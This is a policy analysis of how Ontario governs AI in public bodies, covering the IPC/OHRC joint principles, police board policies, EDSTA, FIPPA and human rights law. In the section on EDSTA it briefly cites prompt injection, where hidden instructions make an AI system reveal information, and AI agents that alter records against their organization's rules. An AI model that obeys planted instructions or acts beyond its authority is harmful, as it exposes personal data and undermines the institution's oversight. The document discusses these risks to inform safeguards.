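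The traceability requirement gives the city some flexibility, because the IPC and the OHRC list training data among the things a record "can include". The list comes from a European Parliament research report on AI in health care, and it suits a diagnostic model trained on a known set of scans better than a general language model. The visibility requirement is stricter, because institutions "must" be transparent about the sources of any personal data used in training. A model trained on large amounts of web text was almost certainly trained on some personal data, so a literal reading would stop the city from buying the chatbot. The IPC and the OHRC probably did not intend that, since they expect institutions to use large language models, but they provide no exception.

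The principles also say that vendors should design and describe their systems so that customers can understand them. The city's main way to achieve this is its contract. In the McMaster case, Kosseim noted that Respondus was outside her jurisdiction, and she held the university responsible for what it bought. She wrote that an institution should not settle for a "black box", and that it was unclear whether McMaster had asked how the algorithm worked or where its training data came from.

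The Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022) is much stricter. The board, a civilian body that sets policy for the city's police, forbids them to adopt AI technology trained on data from an unknown source. Police need its approval for a system whose behaviour they cannot fully explain. The ban is easy to apply but would rule out many commercial products. It makes more sense for a public body to demand more of a system as the consequences of its use grow. Good logs and tests may be enough for a chatbot that quotes public rules, but a closed model should not decide who gets a benefit, because the city could not give a refused applicant a proper reason.

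### Accountable

Each institution should name one or more people to oversee an AI system and pause or retire it if it becomes unsafe or unreliable. This will only help if these people receive the error reports and can stop the system without permission from the department that depends on it.

An institution should assess a system's privacy, human rights and algorithmic risks before using it. A privacy impact assessment mainly examines how personal data is handled, while an algorithmic impact assessment considers how automated decisions affect individuals and communities. Neither assessment guarantees a good result. McMaster published a summary of its privacy assessment in July 2020, before it contracted with Respondus, but the terms still let the company use students' recordings for its own product.

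Affected groups should have a chance to challenge decisions about the design and use of a system, as well as its outputs. Under Kosseim's advice to McMaster, for example, an individual student would explain a flagged event before the university started its formal misconduct process. If the explanation was good, the university would remove the flag and delete any inferences based on it. The York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026) provides for a public channel on the board's website for more general concerns. Staff must acknowledge each submission, and the board receives a summary of concerns about riskier systems and the responses to them.

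Staff should also be able to report violations to an independent oversight body without fear of reprisal. The IPC and the OHRC extend this protection to "members of institutions", which seems to leave out a vendor's engineer, who may be the only person who knows that the training data was obtained unlawfully. The oversight body should have the authority to enforce all six principles and order corrections, but Ontario has no such body for AI.

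### Whether a human reviewer helps

The accountability principle calls for a human in the loop who can intervene in real time, but it does not specify what that person should see or know. Toronto's police board is more precise, requiring a qualified person who can compare the input with the output before anyone acts on it.

Even a qualified person may defer to an automated result. Ontario's directive for its ministries, which appears as background to the Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Policy* (2026), calls this automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated result even when other information contradicts it. The joint principles do not mention this problem. A caseworker with 60 flagged files to clear in a day will also have little time to question the results.

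At McMaster, instructors received a list of flags but could not watch a recording without authorization. The university had reviewed recordings in only two investigations since 2020, and both students faced misconduct charges. This restriction protected students' privacy, but an instructor who confronted a student would at first have only the flags as evidence. Kosseim considered this level of human oversight appropriate. Students may have expected more, because the university had told them in its guidance that the instructor would review the recording if the software flagged them.

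Discrimination is also hard for a reviewer to notice. If software flags dark-skinned students twice as often as others, each flag may still look plausible to an instructor who sees only one class. Toronto's board treats a system as at least a moderate risk if the human in the loop may have difficulty identifying bias. Reviewing individual cases therefore cannot replace comparing error rates across groups.

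Human review is still useful when the reviewer has independent information, such as a pay slip showing that a clerk typed an extra zero. It should work better if reviewers form their own view before they see the system's output, and if overruling the system takes no more paperwork than agreeing with it. An institution can also measure how often reviewers defer to the system. If tests show that one flag in five is wrong, but caseworkers uphold 99 out of 100, the review is correcting few of the errors.

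### Hamilton's police policy

The civilian board that oversees Hamilton's police adopted the six principles in its Policy P-035, effective 23 July 2026. It copied the short statement at the head of each principle almost word for word, but left out the explanations below, which contain the opt-out and the whistleblower protections. The IPC and the OHRC wrote that institutions using AI must prevent and remedy discrimination, but Hamilton's version assigns this duty to "AI systems". The change is unfortunate because software cannot reopen a case or compensate anyone. The same wording appears in the Niagara Police Service Board's *A By-law to Establish the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026), passed two months earlier, so Hamilton probably borrowed it.

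The policy is more concrete than the principles in other respects. Its definition of AI includes rule-based logic, so it clearly covers simple automated programs. It allows AI to support decisions but not to replace human judgment. Before the police acquire a system of moderate, high or critical risk, the chief must give the board the findings of a privacy impact assessment and a human rights AI impact assessment, the source of the training data and evidence of accuracy. The chief must also report publicly every year and maintain a public registry of the systems in use, describing their purposes, capabilities, limitations and data handling.

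The police must notify members of the public when AI affects decisions about them, unless full transparency "may unduly impact the efficacy of investigative techniques or operations". In that case, the chief will try to publish as much as practicable. The exception comes from earlier police policies. Toronto's board used a similar one in 2022, with the stronger phrase "unduly endanger", and York's board used Hamilton's wording in February 2026 without adopting the joint principles.

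As written, the exception in Hamilton's policy does not fit the transparency principle, which requires notice and makes no allowance for investigations. Some secrecy is reasonable, because telling a suspect that software is analyzing his messages could ruin a case. Guidance from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) explains that the province's access law for municipal bodies lets police refuse to release a record if doing so could reasonably be expected to reveal investigative techniques. But that test applies to a particular record, and the person who requested it can appeal to the IPC. Hamilton's policy requires only that transparency "may" have an undue effect, and someone who never receives notice will not know that there is anything to challenge.

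The board could narrow the exception by distinguishing between the existence of a tool and its use in a particular case. Police can disclose that they run face recognition on mugshots, and on what legal basis, without revealing whom they are looking for. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Facial Recognition and Mugshot Databases* (2024) advises police to document their legal authority for these programs, and stresses the importance of informing the public about the source and scope of that authority where the law is uncertain.

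Hamilton's registry could serve this purpose, since the board wrote no investigative exception into it. If the chief lists every tool and withholds only the notice that would compromise a particular case, the policy will come close to what the IPC and the OHRC want. But if the chief relies on the exception to keep tools off the registry, the public may never learn of them. The board does not explicitly rule this out, or require the chief to report each time the police withhold notice. It also left out a safeguard from Toronto's policy, under which police must tell the prosecution if AI may have influenced a decision that could lead to charges. Prosecutors generally have to share relevant information with the defence, so this safeguard could let an accused person who received no notice learn that AI played a part.

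## How the principles relate to Bill 194 and other binding rules

The Hamilton board chose to bind its police to the six principles, but no Ontario statute requires other public bodies to follow them. The closest law is the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024, known as Bill 194. One of its two main parts created EDSTA, whose AI provisions still have no practical effect. The other amended the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), the access and privacy law for provincial institutions, and those amendments are already binding.

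### What EDSTA could require

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* could eventually apply to almost the whole public sector, including ministries, hospitals, universities, municipalities, police boards, school boards and children's aid societies. It covers AI systems that a public body builds or buys, as well as publicly available ones, so a clerk who drafts letters with a free chatbot could bring a city under the Act. The AI rules are in sections 5 to 8, and each depends on a regulation.

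| Section | Duty | What a regulation must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Inform the public about the use of AI | The content, the timing and any exemptions |
| 5(3) | Adopt an accountability framework | Its form, and who is responsible for what |
| 5(4) | Manage risks | The steps to take |
| 5(5) and (6) | Follow requirements and avoid prohibited uses | The requirements and the prohibitions |
| 6 | Disclose certain uses, and have an individual oversee them and provide further information | The uses, and how oversight works |
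| 8 | Meet technical standards | The standards, which the minister sets |

Much of this resembles the transparency and accountability principles, and section 6 would provide a legal basis for keeping a human in the loop. But sections 5 to 8 do not mention accuracy, privacy or discrimination, so cabinet or the minister would have to add the other principles through the detailed rules. Cabinet could also narrow the duties, because section 7 lets it list information that public bodies need not publish.

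Cabinet brought sections 1 to 16 into force on 29 January 2025 through *Order in Council 361/2025*, but no AI duties began that day. Section 5 applies only to public bodies that a regulation names, and only in the circumstances that a regulation describes. No regulation names the city with the benefits screening tool for this purpose. The duty to manage risk also consists of "such steps as may be prescribed", and none have been prescribed yet. In practice, the order gave cabinet and the minister the power to write rules.

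EDSTA lets the minister issue binding directives on cyber security and on digital technology for children without the formal process for regulations, which is faster. The act does not give the minister this power over AI.

### The regulations of March 2026

The government filed two regulations under EDSTA on 23 March 2026, and both took effect on 1 July. Neither deals with AI.

*O. Reg. 51/26* (2026) sets cyber security rules for colleges, universities, many public hospitals, children's aid societies and school boards. They must appoint a senior contact, assess their cyber security within a year and then every two years, and report critical incidents to the ministry within 72 hours. The regulation lists these institutions only for section 2, the cyber security section, so they still have no duties under section 5. It does not list municipalities.

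*O. Reg. 52/26* (2026) requires school boards to give written notice when they disclose the personal data of a pupil under 18 to the outside company behind a software application. The notice goes to the parents if the pupil is under 16, and otherwise to the pupil. If a board bought an AI tutor, parents would learn its name, what data the company receives and why. The board would not have to tell them that the product uses AI or how often it makes mistakes.

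Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) noted that there was no AI regulation. There was still none on 9 September, when the OECD's AI policy catalogue entry, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), described the Act's benefits as depending on whether "regulations are approved". When the government asked for comments on draft regulations in *Digital Ontario*, it mentioned cyber security and children's data but not AI rules. *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* promises continued consultation on "potential requirements for the broader public sector" but gives no date. When the government announced the bill in 2024, in *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online*, it promised to consult the IPC and the OHRC as it developed regulations.

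### Empty shell or foundation

In April 2026 Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, repeated Kosseim's "empty shell" criticism of EDSTA. *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026) reports that he also called the Act "highly laudable" and timely, but objected that the protections are not in the statute itself. He described risks including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message to make an AI system reveal information, and AI agents given so much freedom that they alter records against their organization's rules. He recommended that institutions use the joint principles in the meantime.

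According to the OECD entry, the case for the government's approach is that an enabling law provides a durable foundation while the requirements change with the technology. Phasing in the requirements also gives institutions time to prepare. This argument has some merit, because a statute written in 2024 around chatbots might already need amending to deal with agents, and cabinet can change a regulation much more easily than the Legislature can change an Act.

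However, this argument supports putting the details in regulations, not leaving out every basic duty. The FIPPA half of Bill 194 lists nine things that a privacy impact assessment must contain and lets cabinet add more, so institutions had a usable rule from the start. The Legislature could have treated AI the same way, for example by requiring every public body to publish a list of its AI systems. The flexibility has also been of little use so far, because more than 19 months after the AI sections came into force, there were still no rules to adjust.

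### If a public body broke the AI rules

Even with a full set of regulations, EDSTA would give individuals little legal recourse. Under section 12, nothing in the Act or its regulations creates a private law duty of care, so a person harmed by a breach could not base a negligence claim on EDSTA alone. Under section 13, a failure to comply does not affect the validity of a decision. If a future regulation banned fully automated refusals of housing benefits and the city refused someone that way anyway, the refusal would still stand. The applicant would need another ground to challenge it, such as discrimination or an unfair procedure.

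Under section 14, any other Act or regulation prevails over EDSTA if the two conflict. This protects FIPPA and the Human Rights Code, because cabinet cannot use an AI regulation to weaken them. But a regulation under an unrelated statute could override an AI safeguard.

EDSTA contains no penalties or complaints process and does not mention the IPC. Cabinet could require public bodies to report on their AI systems, but the Act names no independent body to check the reports. The government would be supervising its own ministries as well as other public bodies, which is far short of the independent enforcement that the joint principles call for.

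### What the IPC can enforce under FIPPA

The IPC does have real powers under Ontario's *Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (1990), although they concern personal information, whether or not AI is involved. Protection for whistleblowers began on 29 January 2025, as Dentons, a law firm, notes. The main changes took effect on 1 July 2025:

- **Impact assessments.** Before collecting personal information, an institution must explain in writing why it needs the information, what legal authority it has, who will have access and how it will reduce the risks. The IPC can ask for a copy.
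- **Breaches.** An institution must tell the IPC and the people affected if a theft, loss, or unauthorized use or disclosure creates a real risk of significant harm. Such harm includes humiliation, financial loss and the loss of a job.
- **Reviews and orders.** The IPC can review an institution's practices after a complaint, or if it has other reason to suspect a violation. It can order the institution to stop or change an unlawful practice, or to destroy data.

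Kosseim made recommendations in the McMaster case, but she could now order a university to change how it uses students' recordings if that use broke FIPPA. A successful prompt injection could also be a reportable breach, because the system would have disclosed personal information without authority.

However, the duty to prepare an assessment depends on collecting information, not on deploying an AI system. A ministry that trained a benefits tool on ten-year-old case files would collect nothing new. An institution must update its assessment before it significantly changes the purpose for which it uses the data, but files from before July 2025 may have no assessment to update. The ministry would still need authority for the new use. Without consent or another legal basis, it would have to show that the training is consistent with the purpose for which it obtained the files, which depends partly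 on whether applicants might reasonably have expected that use.

The nine required items also leave out error rates and bias. Cabinet could add both by regulation under FIPPA, a modest step that would turn part of the joint principles into law without using EDSTA.

A wrong prediction also doesn't count as a privacy breach. If the invented tool wrongly flags 500 applicants, nobody has lost or stolen their data, and the use may be fully authorized. The FIPPA rule closest to the validity principle is an older one that requires institutions to take reasonable steps to avoid using inaccurate or outdated personal information. This could cover an income that a clerk entered with an extra zero, but it is less clear whether it covers a score that a model infers from correct data. The rule also exempts information collected for law enforcement, where a mistake can lead to an arrest.

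### Municipal bodies and access to records

Cities, police boards and school boards come under a separate statute, the Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (MFIPPA), which Bill 194 did not update. Bill 97, a budget bill that received royal assent on 24 April 2026, closes most of that gap. The current text of *MFIPPA* (1990) includes matching duties on assessments and breaches, and matching powers for the IPC, from 1 January 2027.

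Until January, the IPC can order a municipal body to stop collecting personal information unlawfully and to destroy what it collected, but it cannot order the body to stop using information unlawfully. This is a serious weakness for AI. For example, a city might lawfully collect applicants' files and then let a vendor train a commercial product on them without authority. The IPC could investigate and publish its findings, but it could not order the city to stop.

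Bill 97 also made government records harder to obtain, which works against the transparency principle. The law firm summary *Bill 97 Explained*, from WeirFoulds, reports that institutions now have 45 business days to answer a request, up from 30 calendar days. FIPPA also no longer covers records held only in ministers' offices. The IPC criticized this exclusion, which applies retroactively to 1988. If a minister's staff discussed the known faults of an AI system before approving it, the public may have no right to see records of the discussion.

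Another exclusion could affect AI in schools more directly. According to BLG's *Major access to information and privacy reform comes to Ontario* (2026), both access laws now exclude certain records "prepared or collected under" EDSTA, including those that name third-party applications with authorized access to students' personal information. BLG, also a law firm, notes that it is uncertain how close the link to EDSTA must be. A journalist who wants to compare the AI tools used by every board might therefore not get the lists, even though a parent will learn the name of the AI tutor her own child uses.

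### Complaints under the Human Rights Code

Ontario's Human Rights Code applies to AI systems without any new regulation. Anyone who believes an AI system discriminated against them can apply to the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, which can order compensation or a change in practice.

If group B shares a protected characteristic, an applicant from that group whom the invented tool wrongly flagged would have to connect the harm to that characteristic, but would not have to prove a breach of the joint principles or of EDSTA. Her best evidence would be the difference between the 4% and 14% error rates, which she could not calculate from her own file. A city that followed the joint principles would have tested for this difference before using the tool, and its records could help her case. Ignorance is no defence to discrimination, so the risk of creating such evidence is a poor reason for a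 cautious lawyer to avoid the tests.

The joint principles carry limited weight at the Tribunal. It must consider an OHRC policy approved under section 30 of the Code if a party asks it to, but the principles are not such a policy, though a party can still cite them as guidance. Someone with both discrimination and privacy complaints may also need a second proceeding, because the Tribunal does not enforce privacy law and the IPC cannot rule on discrimination.

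### The directive for ministries and provincial agencies

Within the provincial government, the most detailed binding rules on AI are in the *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*. It took effect on 1 December 2024, more than a year before the joint principles came out in January 2026. It applies to ministries and provincial agencies, but not to cities or universities.

A ministry must document the problem it wants AI to solve, decide whether AI is justified, determine the level of risk, apply controls proportionate to that risk and keep monitoring. It also reports its uses of AI every year, and the government publishes a list. The ministry must disclose when people deal directly with an AI system or when one is involved in a decision about them, and it must give them a way to ask about it. The Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers, can grant exemptions in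 exceptional circumstances.

In their letter to the head of the public service, Kosseim and DeGuire set the directive's principles beside their own and described the two as complementary. The main differences, including some that the letter does not discuss, are:

| | Provincial directive | Joint principles |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding on ministries and agencies | Guidance for the whole public sector |
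| Public benefit | A separate principle | An underlying aim |
| Whether to use AI at all | Only for a defined purpose and in proportion to the problem | No separate test |
| Scaling to risk | Controls in proportion to risk | High-risk category only for opting out |
| Challenging a decision | Existing appeals only | Right of review, and an opt-out for high-risk automated decisions |
| Oversight | Inside government | Independent body with power to enforce |

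The two commissioners acknowledge that they have no separate principle on public benefit, explaining that the public interest underlies all six of theirs. They do not comment on the lack of a proportionality test, which seems the more important omission. For example, a provincial museum might want to admit its members by face recognition. The system could be accurate, secure and equally reliable for everyone, but still unnecessary because a membership card would do. The data minimization rule in the joint principles might cover this, but the directive requires the museum to address whether the system is necessary before it starts.

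The letter is also more specific about testing than the joint principles are. In it, the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the IPC say that institutions should independently verify how a system performs in real conditions, without relying on "assumptions or vendor assurances".

The texts disagree most sharply over challenging decisions. The directive gives people a way to ask about a ministry's use of AI, but states that this "does not create a new avenue for seeking review of decisions". The joint principles call for both review and an opt-out. Kosseim and DeGuire did not address this conflict because they compared only the directive's principles, not its detailed requirements. A ministry can satisfy both texts by offering its own reconsideration process, since the directive does not forbid one. But officials short of money or staff will probably do only what the binding rules require.

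Public bodies outside the provincial government can choose between two sets of recommended principles. On its page about the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, the government suggests that organizations use the directive's principles when they write their own AI policies, and it does not mention the joint ones. The government could fairly easily bring the two sets closer together when it reviews the directive, which it must do at least every two years. The first review is due by about the end of 2026.

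### The regulators' call for legislation on health AI

Canada's privacy regulators adopted a resolution on health AI on 15 September 2026, but it does not bind any government. It calls for legislation covering all six principles, including the one on human rights, although privacy regulators do not enforce human rights law.

Regulations under EDSTA could meet only part of this request in Ontario. Cabinet could name a public hospital under section 5 and require it to test its diagnostic software. It could not impose that requirement on a family doctor who uses an AI scribe in a private practice, because EDSTA covers only public sector bodies. Ontario's health privacy law applies to that doctor, but it mainly governs how she handles patients' information. To make all six principles binding wherever patients receive care, the province would need a new statute as well as the missing regulations.
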